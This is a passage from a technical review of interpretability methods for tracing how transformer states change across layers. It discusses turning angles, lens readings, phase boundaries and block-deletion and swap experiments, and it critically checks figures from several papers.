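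Even when a lens works well, its success is evidence about the format of the states, not about how the model uses them. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for chat. On general text, the lens's predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of chat conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responds to users, but its states could still be decoded with the original lens.

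## Locating the depths at which a trajectory changes

A lens or a Procrustes fit compares layers that the analyst has already chosen. The analyst can find layers worth comparing by taking the same measurements at every block and looking for depths where the measurements change. These depths form a short list of candidates to test by intervention. The measurements alone can't show what the blocks at those depths do, and a careless search will find phases even in a network that has none.

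### Five measurements at every block

Let w_l be the write of block l, so that h_(l+1) = h_l + w_l. The analyst plots five quantities against depth:

- relative write size, ‖w_l‖ / ‖h_l‖;
- the write–state angle, between w_l and h_l;
- the turning angle, between w_l and the previous write, w_(l−1);
- the rotation remainder, which is the share of the next layer's variance that a rotation fitted on other passages fails to explain;
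- the lens change, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens readings before and after the block.

The size of a write and its angle to the state together determine the cosine between successive states, so the cosine alone doesn't show which of them has changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, *Transformer Dynamics* reports that this cosine rose with depth even though the writes grew larger. Either the states grew faster than the writes, or the writes became more closely aligned with the states.

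Every measurement except write size needs a baseline. To get it, the analyst repeats the measurement with shuffled writes, giving each state the write that the block produced for another prompt. For the turning angle, the baseline compares one prompt's write with another prompt's write at the previous block. The analyst then subtracts the baseline from the original measurement, and the difference depends on the match between an input and its own writes. Plotting the baseline as well is useful because a block that adds the same new vector to every state may change only the baseline.

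### What the combinations mean

| What the block does | Write–state angle | Rotation remainder | Lens change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens the state | Near 0 | Small, and a scale factor alone fits as well | Small |
| Turns existing content | Slightly over 90 degrees | Small, but a scale factor alone fits badly | Small or large |
| Adds new content | Near 90 degrees | Large | Small or large |
| Changes the forming prediction | Any | Any | Larger than with shuffled writes |

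A block can do several of these at once. Noise and new content look the same in the angle and the remainder, so distinguishing them requires the lens or an intervention.

To turn a state without changing its length, a block's write must be at more than 90 degrees to the state, because a write at exactly 90 degrees also lengthens it. For a turn of angle θ, the write must be 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the state, and the cosine between them must be −sin(θ/2). For a turn of 26 degrees, the write is 0.45 times as long as the state and the cosine is −0.22. A negative cosine therefore does not always mean that the block is erasing something.

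The turning angle is the angle between a block's write and the previous one. If it is below 90 degrees, the block continues in the same direction, and if it is above 90 degrees, the block partly undoes the previous write.

### Resampling prompts

Tokens from the same prompt are not independent observations. Suppose there are 20 prompts of 100 tokens each, and measurements from tokens in the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05. The average over all 2,000 tokens is then only as precise as an average over 336 independent tokens.

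The analyst should therefore draw 20 whole prompts with replacement, recompute every curve, note where the largest change falls, and repeat this many times. If the change falls at block 16 in nearly every resample, the location is stable for this kind of text. If it varies between blocks 9 and 22, the curve probably has no sharp change.

The largest of 30 differences between neighbouring blocks will look large even if the differences are due to chance. To avoid being misled, the analyst can use half of the prompts to choose the depth and the other half to measure the change there. The next step is to repeat the search with other kinds of text and other models, matching depths both by block number and as a fraction of the network's total depth.

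### The first and last blocks

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the states before and after each block for two million tokens of web text. In the 24-block Pythia-410m, the first and last blocks each turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while the blocks in between each turned it by about 26 degrees (0.45 radians).

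A search that includes the first and last blocks will nearly always find the largest change in one of them. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) avoids part of this problem by leaving the input embedding out of the trajectory, so the step from the embedding to the first block doesn't count. How many blocks to exclude at the output end depends on the model. In OPT models, Liu and colleagues found that the last block did not rotate the state much on average, and they suspect that the last few blocks carry out a fixed operation together.

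A few tokens also need separate treatment. Liu and colleagues ran PCA on the vectors formed by each token's 24 angles and found two clusters. In the larger cluster, which contained 99.6% of the tokens, the middle blocks turned the state by similar amounts. In the smaller one, the state almost stopped turning after the early blocks. The tokens they checked from this smaller cluster were the first tokens of documents. This is consistent with massive activations, which keep a first token's state nearly constant.

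They also compute a loss at each depth by passing the intermediate state through the model's last block, then through the final normalisation and unembedding, and measuring how well the result predicts the next token. Including the last block accounts for its unusual 90-degree turn. An ordinary logit lens would leave out that turn, so its predictions could be poor even at a layer that already holds the information the last block needs.

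### Do even steps mean similar blocks?

Across Pythia models of different depths, Liu and colleagues found that the average turn in the middle blocks was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks. If the writes are at right angles to the states and to one another, the cosine with the starting state would be 0.10 after 22 turns of 0.45 radians, but 0.33 after 44 turns of half that size. The deeper model would therefore change its states less overall, unless its writes reinforced one another.

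They found only a weak correlation between successive writes and take this as evidence against a smooth path through the network. But weak correlations can add up over many writes. If 22 writes of equal length all have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, the squared length of their sum is 3.1 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

To interpret the angles, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network's blocks had independent weights, the small networks' trajectories turned evenly across depth, their successive writes were close to 90 degrees apart, and their loss fell in inverse proportion to depth. Language models showed a similar pattern. In a fit to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, the depth-dependent part of the loss fell as depth to the power −1.2, with a standard error of 0.3. They conclude that most middle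 blocks make similar contributions, whose errors partly average out, but acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

Similar turning angles across blocks do not show that the blocks have the same function. When Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia-12b recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they found two groups of layers with different roles. If the lens change picks out a depth, the absence of a jump in the angles there is therefore no reason to rule it out.

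### The change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found that states at neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B had very high cosine similarities at every depth, often close to 1. They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to point in a narrow range of directions. But anisotropy mainly explains why different tokens have similar states at the same layer. Small writes are enough to explain why one token's states are similar at neighbouring layers, and a large component shared across tokens adds to that similarity only by making the state longer relative to its writes.

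Their measurements of the writes showed much more structure. The drop in relative write size near the middle of the network, noted earlier, was sharpest for attention and occurred where the write–state cosine turned positive. At about the same depth, the logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final output, and their top five tokens began to overlap much more with the final top five.

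The drop in relative write size comes at least partly from the writes becoming shorter. If the writes start at 0.3 times the length of the state and keep their length, growth of the state can reduce the ratio by at most 23% from one block to the next. Any larger drop between consecutive blocks means that the writes have shortened.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities for the current token instead of computing results for later blocks to build on. When they also skipped blocks one at a time, those in the second half had little effect on later blocks' writes or on later tokens, but affected the current prediction about as much as early blocks did. Because several measurements agree, the midpoint is a much stronger candidate depth than one identified by a drop in a single curve. The logit lens is the weakest evidence, since it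 may fail in the first half only because the read-out can't decode the format of those states.

These curves come from only ten mathematics problems, but other Llama models showed a similar pattern. Qwen 3 32B, however, used all its layers, and the early ones mattered less than the late ones.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models do more of their computation in later blocks when problems are harder. Using 20 examples at each level of difficulty, they found no such shift for competition mathematics or for questions that require several facts. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that in Pythia the write–state cosine fell as questions required more steps. The two results are compatible, because a block can write something different for a harder question even if the computation stays at the same depths.

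Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Carry-over between layers would also produce some of this pattern, because both models start from the same token, end near similar predictions, and change gradually in between.

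### What turning angle to expect

If successive writes had independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the turning angle would usually be within a few degrees of 90 degrees (1.57 radians). *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this baseline for single words from 100 sentences and from the opening paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and counts turns unusually far above or below it.

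In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found turning angles above 90 degrees in five of seven language model families. The cosine between successive writes averaged about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens, an angle of about 102 degrees. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. It was absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models, and appeared in OLMo models only during training.

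They interpret this as each block partly reversing the previous block's write. The reversal is modest, since the sum of two equally long writes with a cosine of −0.2 is still 89% as long as it would be if they were at right angles.

Patrawala and colleagues compared the cosines with two baselines. For random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. When they drew each write independently from its own layer's real writes, typical reversals were only about three standard deviations from the mean. The second baseline is more useful because it includes any direction that all the writes at a layer share. It matters even more for angles well below 90 degrees, which a shared drift can produce without any link between a particular input's writes.

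### Curvature and reasoning

Pandey and colleagues found turning angles far below 90 degrees. They gave GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B 150 short prompts, 30 in each of five groups. The lexical prompts vary the wording around one word ("cat", "a small cat"), while the reasoning prompts ask for a conclusion ("A is greater than B. B is greater than C…"). Using the token-averaged states, they defined curvature as the mean turning angle over all layers, in radians:

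| Prompts | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variation | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Semantic categories | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogy | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The abstract gives a range of 0.71 to 0.83 for reasoning and analogy together, but that range covers only reasoning. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature measures how complex a computation is, and that it could flag difficult inputs without a trained classifier.

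All of these values are well below 1.57, so even the reasoning prompts have straighter paths than random writes would give. The obvious explanation is a drift that all prompts share. If each write is the sum of a shared part of length s and an independent part of length e, the cosine between successive writes is s²/(s² + e²). The independent part would then be 0.22 times as long as the shared part for GPT-2's curvature of 0.31, and 0.64 times as long for a curvature of 0.78. If so, the prompt-specific part of each write is larger, relative to the shared drift, for reasoning prompts. That difference may be real, but it needn't reflect a more complex computation.

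Averaging over tokens makes the drift look stronger. Suppose each token's writes have a shared part of length 1 and an independent part of length 2. The turning angle is then 1.37 radians for a single token and 0.78 radians for an average over ten tokens, and the latter is the same as the reasoning result in GPT-2.

This effect would make longer prompts straighter, so it can't explain why the reasoning prompts, which are longer, have more curvature. Prompt length could still matter because first tokens behave unusually. Patrawala and colleagues found no reversals on the first token of texts processed by Llama. When GPT-2's prompt is just "cat", the average may include only the first token, while in a reasoning prompt that token is one of many.

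A better comparison would use prompts of equal length and leave out the first token. It would also subtract the average write over all prompts at each block before computing the angles. If the reasoning prompts still had more curvature, shared drift could not explain the difference. Variants of one word, such as "cat" and "a cat", should be resampled together because they are not independent prompts.

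### Checking the numbers and the controls

The curvature values also have to fit the cosines that Pandey and colleagues report between neighbouring states. A straight path can change a state's direction by at most 180 degrees in total, however many steps it takes, and each bend can add at most its own turning angle. For any trajectory, therefore,

sum of angles between neighbouring states ≤ π + sum of turning angles

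GPT-2 has 11 turning angles, so a mean of 0.31 allows a total of 6.6 radians. The cosines reported for GPT-2 imply at least 8.7 radians, even using the highest value in each range. Both results can be right only if the lexical prompts had much higher cosines than the prompts overall, averaging about 0.85 over all 12 steps. Pandey and colleagues don't report the cosines by group. The discrepancy is worth checking before anyone uses these values.

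According to the paper's abstract, all the main effects vanish when the layers are shuffled. This is weak evidence that the effects involve more than carry-over between neighbouring layers. Shuffling puts distant layers next to each other, which destroys this carry-over, so an effect that came entirely from it would also vanish.

For curvature, shuffling the layers must remove any difference between groups. Any three distinct states form a triangle whose angles add up to 180 degrees. In a random order, each angle is equally likely to be at the middle state, so the average angle there is 60 degrees. The path therefore turns by 120 degrees, or 2.09 radians, on average over all shuffles, whether the states come from reasoning prompts, lexical prompts, untrained networks or random points. Pandey and colleagues give no curvature values for shuffled layers, but those values would have been uninformative.

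The untrained network is a more useful control. Its differences in curvature between groups were less than 0.05 radians, so the larger differences in the trained network depend on training. But the unusual behaviour of first tokens may also come from training, so this control doesn't rule it out as the cause of those differences.

Pandey and colleagues scaled all states to unit length, then subtracted the average distance between prompts in the same category from the average distance to prompts in other categories. The difference rose from about zero in early layers to peaks of 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random category labels, the best control in the study. Copying a state forward would leave the separation unchanged, so a rise like this would require writes related to the categories. The depths at which the separation rises are therefore better candidates for where the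 trajectory changes than the depths at which curvature peaks.

The same reasoning applies to ambiguous words. The states of a word such as "bank" in two different contexts reportedly began to move apart about 20 to 25% of the way through the network and ended about six times as far apart as they started, while the states of unambiguous control words hardly separated. The small separation in the control words is surprising, because attention should bring different surrounding words into their states too. The figure for this result is also the one whose caption mentions mock data.

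### Do the curves have three phases?

Pandey and colleagues define the boundaries of their three phases as one quarter and three quarters of the depth, so the consistency they report in these boundaries across the three models comes from the definition. Their results could show that the average cosine differs between the phases, but not that it changes at the boundaries.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, estimated the boundaries between phases from data. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and found the directions that each lens corrected most strongly. The similarity of these directions between neighbouring layers rose, levelled off and then fell with depth. They split this curve at its midpoint and, in each half, placed a boundary at the point furthest from a straight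 line between the ends. On average, the three resulting phases covered 20%, 59% and 21% of the network.

This method finds two boundaries in any smooth arch. For the curve y = x(1 − x), which has no sudden change, it places them at exactly 25% and 75% of the depth.

Comparing models of different depths provides better evidence. Lombardo and colleagues found that the first and last phases covered nearly the same number of layers regardless of the model's depth, while the middle phase was longer in deeper models. If the same arch were stretched over more layers, all three phases would grow in proportion. The ends of the networks therefore seem to differ from the middle, as the angles in Pythia also suggest, even if the exact boundaries depend partly on the method.

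The choice of measurement can also hide a change. Lombardo and colleagues report that writes are nearly at right angles to the state at every depth, but they average the absolute value of the cosine. That average would not show a change from −0.1 to +0.1, like the sign change that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. The effective number of dimensions did separate the three phases, growing in the first, staying stable in the second and shrinking in the third.

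The depth at which a prediction seems to form also depends on the lens. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens of Lombardo and colleagues ranked the final token first about 20% of the time from layer 1, while the logit lens almost never did so until the last phase. They infer that the prediction is present early but hidden in overlapping directions. But a trained lens can also forecast the final token, so this result needs the constant-lens and shuffled-target controls.

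A boundary is more convincing if a curve with a sudden step fits data from new prompts better than a smooth curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The boundary should also appear at the same block in a second, independent measurement. If write size is smaller and the lens change is larger at block 16 than at neighbouring blocks, block 16 is a good place to intervene.

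## Checking by intervention whether computation is preserved

Suppose a network's state is (10, 0). Block i adds (0, 0.5). The next block, j, adds (0, 2) only if the second coordinate of the state it receives exceeds 0.25. The states are then (10, 0), (10, 0.5) and (10, 2.5), and the cosine similarity across block i is 0.999. If an analyst removes block i, the second coordinate stays at 0 and block j adds nothing, so block j's contribution depends entirely on block i even though block i barely changes the state.

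In a second network, block j writes (0, 2) whatever it receives. The states are identical to those in the first network, so comparing them with similarity scores, maps or lens readings can't distinguish the two networks. The analyst can distinguish them by removing block i, because block j then still writes (0, 2) only in the second network. The depths where a trajectory changes are good places to try such an intervention.

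### Deleting a block

When the analyst deletes a block, the next one receives h_l instead of h_(l+1). If the output hardly changes, the later blocks can compute nearly the same result from the earlier state, at least on the inputs tested.

Veit and colleagues could delete almost any single block from their 54-block image network without seriously hurting its performance. Their 200-layer network for ImageNet behaved similarly, though the blocks that shrink the image mattered more. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

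Veit and colleagues explain this robustness by counting the routes through a residual network. The signal can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n routes. Deleting one block removes half of these routes, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network removes its only route. They conclude that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined and none of which is essential.

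Counting routes makes the blocks look more independent than they are. A block applies a non-linear function to the sum of everything that reaches it, so the routes don't make separate contributions. The first toy network has four routes, and deleting block i leaves two, including the one through block j alone. Block j adds nothing on that route, because it writes only when block i has written first.

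Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and deeper models kept more. A 28% loss is sizeable for a change to one or two layers. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the predictions became very uncertain. Lad and colleagues therefore regard that layer as an extension of the token embedding.

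The output is not the only thing to measure after a deletion. Csordás and colleagues skipped block s and measured how much the write of each later block l changed:

‖w_l − w̄_l‖ / ‖w_l‖

Here w_l is the normal write and w̄_l is the write after the deletion. For block j, the value is 1 in the first toy network and 0 in the second. The value is a maximum over tokens and prompts rather than an average, because a model may need some of its later computations only rarely. The late blocks of Llama 3.1 70B affected the current prediction but had little effect on one another's writes. They resemble block j in the second toy network, which contributes to the result without depending on its predecessor.

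*From Words to Amino Acids* used the same kind of measurement on protein models. It found that the layers with little effect on later computation also had high CKA with one another, and took this as further evidence that those layers only refine the prediction. But the two results are not fully independent. If the writes in those layers are short compared with the state, CKA will usually be high, and deleting one write will change the next block's input very little.

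### Swapping and reordering blocks

Swapping two adjacent blocks keeps both but changes the input to each. In the first toy network, block j now runs first. The second coordinate of its input is 0, so it adds nothing, and the final state is (10, 0.5).

Lad and colleagues compared each swap with a deletion that left the other layers in the same order, such as 1-2-4-3-5 with 1-2-4-5. In the middle of the networks, the swap did less damage than the deletion, so layer 3's write is still useful after layer 4's. They take this as evidence that some of the operations can run in either order. Carry-over makes reordering easier because layer 3's input differs from its usual one only by layer 4's write.

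Veit and colleagues had already swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks in their image network, including blocks far apart. The error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made more drastic changes to how the middle layers of Llama2-7B ran, without retraining the model. They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. They tested the changed model on science questions, common-sense questions, word prediction and GSM8K mathematics problems. They ran similar tests on BERT-Large, an older language model, which they fine-tuned for each task.

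- Skipping a few middle layers reduced performance gradually.
- Running the middle layers in reverse order did less harm than skipping them, and random orders did less harm than reverse order.
- Running them side by side on the same input and averaging the results also did less harm than skipping them, except on mathematics.
- Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the central one did the most harm.

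Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it. If the functions were all the same, replacing the middle layers with copies of one would change nothing, so the harm it caused supports the claim that they differ. The amount of harm doesn't show how much they differ, though, because running one layer repeatedly also made the states drift away from their usual range, which gave later layers unfamiliar inputs.

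The evidence for a shared space varies in strength. Sun and colleagues report high cosine similarity between the middle layers, but carry-over would produce this even without a shared space. Skipping one layer is also a weak test, because the next layer still receives mostly its usual input. Reversing or shuffling the layers gives better evidence, since this moves dozens of writes and the model still performs better than it does without those layers. The layers must therefore be able to extract something useful from states quite unlike their usual inputs.

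The result for layers run in parallel needs to be corrected for the size of their writes. Averaging the outputs of M layers gives the original state plus 1/M of the sum of their writes, so each write shrinks by a factor of M. Sun and colleagues found that feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved performance, and that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to M. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have added something. But M passes would also restore the writes to about their original total size, which could explain much of the improvement.

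Performance on mathematics and reasoning tasks fell most under several of these changes, including reversal. In one answer, the model with side-by-side layers set up the right multiplications but gave 50.50 for 16.50 × 3. An average over easier tasks could hide this dependence on layer order. Pythia-6.9B was also less robust than Llama2-7B, especially to reordering, so results from one model family may not hold for another.

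### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine their interventions with other measurements to propose four stages of processing:

1. Detokenisation, in which the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering, in which it builds up information about the context.
3. Prediction ensembling, in which many components together turn that information into candidates for the next token.
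4. Residual sharpening, in which the last layers suppress unwanted candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

Deleting or swapping the outermost layers damages the network, which supports treating the first and last stages as separate. These interventions can't separate the second stage from the third, because the network is robust to them in both. That boundary depends on logit lens predictions, which move little towards the final prediction before the midpoint, and on counts of MLP neurons that strongly promote particular tokens. Such neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the network.

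To test whether neurons act as an ensemble, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than classifiers that used one. This is weak evidence that the model combines the neurons as votes, since a classifier can ignore extra inputs and will rarely do worse with them. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between their proposed stages of inference fuzzy, and add that the model may process some kinds of token differently.

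### Removing a write from one block's input

Deleting block s changes the input of every later block. To find out whether a particular block l uses the write of s directly, the analyst subtracts the write from that block's input only:

c_s = h_(s+1) − h_s

h̄_l = h_l − c_s

The analyst then recomputes block l and compares its write with the original. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the procedure in this form in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. Csordás and colleagues used it earlier on Llama 3.1 70B. Their printed formula subtracts the whole state h_s, but their description shows that they mean the write. When they measured only effects on later tokens, a few pairs of blocks stood out, some far apart. They suggest that these pairs belong to mechanisms such as induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

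Selective removal misses indirect dependence. For example, we can add a third block, k, to the first toy network so that k depends on block i only through block j. Block k writes (0, 4) if the second coordinate of its input exceeds 1, and it normally receives (10, 2.5). Subtracting block i's write from that input gives (10, 2), so k still writes. But deleting block i stops block j from writing, so k receives (10, 0) and writes nothing.

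*The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes a similar distinction for the model's output. The total effect of changing a component includes the resulting changes in later components, while the direct effect is measured with all other components held at their original values.

Zhang and colleagues found that removing writes from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B disturbed later layers more than removing writes from the outer layers. They conclude that the model forms abstract rules in the middle layers and uses them later. Controlling for the size of the writes would strengthen this conclusion, because removing a larger write changes the input to later layers more, whatever the write contains. Their experiment on attention heads in a Gemma model has a better comparison. They ranked the heads by a score for combining information, computed from how the sizes of the heads' outputs varied together. Removing the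 highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the lowest-ranked heads reduced it least.

### The connected component

Let g_i(h) be the write of block i when it receives the state h. If blocks i and j run in that order, the result is

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

Without block i, block j would write g_j(h). The difference between that and its actual write is the part that requires both blocks:

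δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This is the connected component of the two blocks. In the first toy network it is (0, 2) − (0, 0) = (0, 2), which is everything block j writes. In the second it is (0, 2) − (0, 2) = (0, 0).

For two adjacent blocks, we can express the other interventions in terms of δ. Let δ′ = g_i(h + g_j(h)) − g_i(h) be the component for the opposite order.

| Intervention | Change in the state after both blocks |
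|---|---|
| Delete block i | −g_i(h) − δ |
| Delete block j | −g_j(h) − δ |
| Swap the blocks | δ′ − δ |
| Remove i's write from j's input only | −δ |

Deleting a block removes both its own contribution and its effect on the next block. Swapping two blocks can be harmless even when they depend strongly on each other, as long as δ and δ′ are equal. For example, if each block adds half of its input, δ and δ′ are both 0.25h and the order makes no difference. Selective removal isolates δ when the blocks are neighbours. When they are further apart, it leaves in place the writes of the blocks between them, which may also depend on block i.

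Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, extend the component to larger sets. Let H_S be the state that results from running only the blocks in a set S, in their normal order, and skipping the rest. For two blocks,

U_ij = H_ij − H_i − H_j + h

which simplifies to δ. For three blocks, subtracting every pair removes each single block's effect twice, so the formula has to add the single blocks back:

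U_ijk = H_ijk − (H_ij + H_ik + H_jk) + (H_i + H_j + H_k) − h

In the three-block toy network, the second coordinates give 6.5 − (2.5 + 0.5 + 0) + (0.5 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 4, which is the whole write of block k. The general formula for a set T of blocks is

U_T = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) H_S

where the sum runs over every subset S of T, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of blocks in S. A set of k blocks has 2^k subsets and needs a run for each, so Kim and Lim stop at six blocks.

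They divide the length of U_T by the length of the last block's write when all the earlier blocks are present. This ratio is 1 in the first toy network and in its three-block version, and 0 in the second toy network. It can exceed 1, so it is not a fraction of the write. At a ratio of 0.54, U_T accounts for only 29% of the write's squared length if it is at right angles to what the block would have written anyway.

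### How the component changes in training

Kim and Lim measured sets of two to six adjacent blocks in seven language models, using Wikipedia text and checkpoints saved during training. They compared the last checkpoint they used with the untrained network, or with the earliest released checkpoint if the untrained network was not available. The table gives their results for two blocks. The deletion columns show the factor by which perplexity rose when they subtracted the component, or a random vector of the same length, from the state just after the second block.

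| Model | Component, start | Component, end | Perplexity, component deleted | Perplexity, random deletion | Correlation with CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 11.8× | 3.5× | −0.52 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 14.5× | 2.1× | −0.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.58 | 10.8× | 2.3× | −0.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 6.7× | 3.5× | −0.54 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 6.6× | 3.0× | −0.19 |
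| OLMo-1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 218× | 18.6× | −0.48 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.3× | 1.2× | −0.48 |

The component grew in every model and for every set size. In Pythia-1.4B, this growth became clear only after about 2 billion tokens of training. OLMo's earliest checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, so its starting value may already include some learned dependence.

The starting values are well above zero because a block's write changes a little whenever its input changes. Suppose block j normalises its input and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix. If block i adds a random vector 0.3 times as long as the state, the direction of block j's input changes by 16.7 degrees and its write changes by about 0.29 of its length. Starting values of 0.30 to 0.43 therefore don't require any special interaction between blocks.

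For six blocks, the normalised component rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. These figures are harder to interpret, because a value near 1 could come from many small irregularities instead of a single six-step computation. The six-block component is an alternating sum of 32 versions of the last block's write, one for each combination of the five earlier blocks. If each version differed from a smooth pattern by an unrelated vector 0.2 times as long as the write, the sum would have length 0.2 × √32, or 1.13.

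Deleting the component tests whether it matters to the output. In all 35 combinations of model and set size, this raised perplexity more than deleting a random vector of the same length. For three blocks in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the component multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For four blocks in Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.1 and 1.04. Kim and Lim write in their introduction that the gap exceeds two orders of magnitude in the largest models, but it does in only one of the 35 cases.

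Kim and Lim attribute the difference entirely to the deleted direction being the connected component. The result is consistent across 35 cases, so the component is unlikely to be a meaningless remainder. But the difference could have a simpler cause. A random vector spreads evenly over thousands of directions, most of which later blocks may hardly use, while the component comes from real writes and lies along directions the network uses. A component taken from another token and rescaled to the same length would be a stricter control, for the same reason that shuffled writes are a better baseline for CKA than random ones.

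The largest factors also suggest that the whole model broke down. Multiplying Pythia-6.9B's perplexity of 19.3 by 809 gives about 15,600, which means the model can barely predict the next token. This may be because the deletion disturbed a massive activation, which depends on particular early blocks.

### Similar layers and dependent layers

The correlation between CKA and the two-block component was negative in all seven models, from −0.66 to −0.19, so layers with more similar states tended to depend less on each other. This agrees with the usual reading of similarity as a sign of little new computation, but the size of the writes could produce much of the correlation. In the random-matrix example, which has no learned interaction between blocks, increasing the earlier write from 0.3 to 1.0 times the length of the state lowers the cosine across block i from 0.96 to 0.71 and raises the component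 from 0.29 to 0.77. Kim and Lim acknowledge that they do not normalise for the size of the earlier blocks' writes.

An analyst can correct for this by replacing block i's write with a write of the same length from another input, then measuring how much block j's write differs from g_j(h). If the difference is as large as the real component, block j is responding to the size or general direction of the earlier write, and the content specific to this input adds little.

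The weakest correlation, −0.19, would be hard to distinguish from zero if it came only from the 31 adjacent pairs in a 32-layer model. Kim and Lim say the correlation covers all pairs of layers, but they also say that all their measurements use adjacent pairs.

They then used both measures to choose which blocks to prune, or remove to make the model smaller. For runs of two, three and four consecutive blocks, they removed the run with the highest CKA and, separately, the run with the weakest component. In the Pythia models, the resulting perplexities were within 8% of each other in 10 of 15 comparisons. Removing the high-CKA run gave the lower perplexity in 12 of the 15, so CKA was the better guide for pruning those models.

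The two measures disagreed in several cases:

- **Amber-7B.** The runs with the highest CKA should have been safe to remove, but removing them gave perplexities of 55.7, 32.1 and 49.9. The runs with the lowest CKA gave only 26.9, 25.7 and 34.8. The rank correlation between CKA and the damage was close to zero (+0.18, +0.01 and −0.07), while for the component it was +0.57, +0.49 and +0.32.
- **Pythia-1B, two blocks.** The component was weakest for blocks 1 and 2, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. CKA correctly marked this pair as the riskiest and chose blocks 8 and 9, which gave 76.3.
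- **OLMo-1B, three blocks.** CKA chose blocks 10 to 12 as the safest, while the component marked the same blocks as the riskiest. Removing them gave a perplexity of 124.0, less than the 138.2 for the run that the component had chosen as safe.

The Pythia-1B result shows that a weak component measured within a pair of blocks doesn't include the contribution each block makes by itself or the dependence of later blocks on the pair. Blocks 1 and 2 may depend little on each other while every later block depends on both.

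### How a network can survive deletions and still depend on its blocks

In a modified version of the toy network, block j acts as a backup for block i. Block i still writes (0, 0.5), but block j now writes (0, 0.5) only if the second coordinate is below 0.25. With both blocks in place, the final state is (10, 0.5). Deleting either block alone doesn't change the final state, so both appear useless. Deleting both changes it to (10, 0).

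The connected component here is (0, 0) − (0, 0.5) = (0, −0.5), because block i's write stops block j from writing. The network survives the deletion of block i precisely because block j depends on it. In language models, researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect. (It also breaks the normalised measure, since block j's usual write has length zero.)

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a related pattern in image networks that combine Mamba and attention blocks. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the size of the network. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual losses. The losses compounded much less under equally large changes with scrambled content, so the blocks must jointly carry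 information that single deletions don't reveal.

Dependence can also be strong but rare. Suppose a two-block computation matters for one token in a hundred, and deleting it adds 5 nats to the loss on that token. The average loss then rises by 0.05 nats and perplexity by about 5%, so the network would look robust on general text. Lad and colleagues note that their averages over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

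A third possibility is that the dependent part of a write is long but has little effect on the output. Sun and colleagues found that Llama2-7B was robust, which doesn't contradict the large components in Pythia, because those components may have little effect and because Pythia was the less robust model in their tests.

### Unfamiliar inputs

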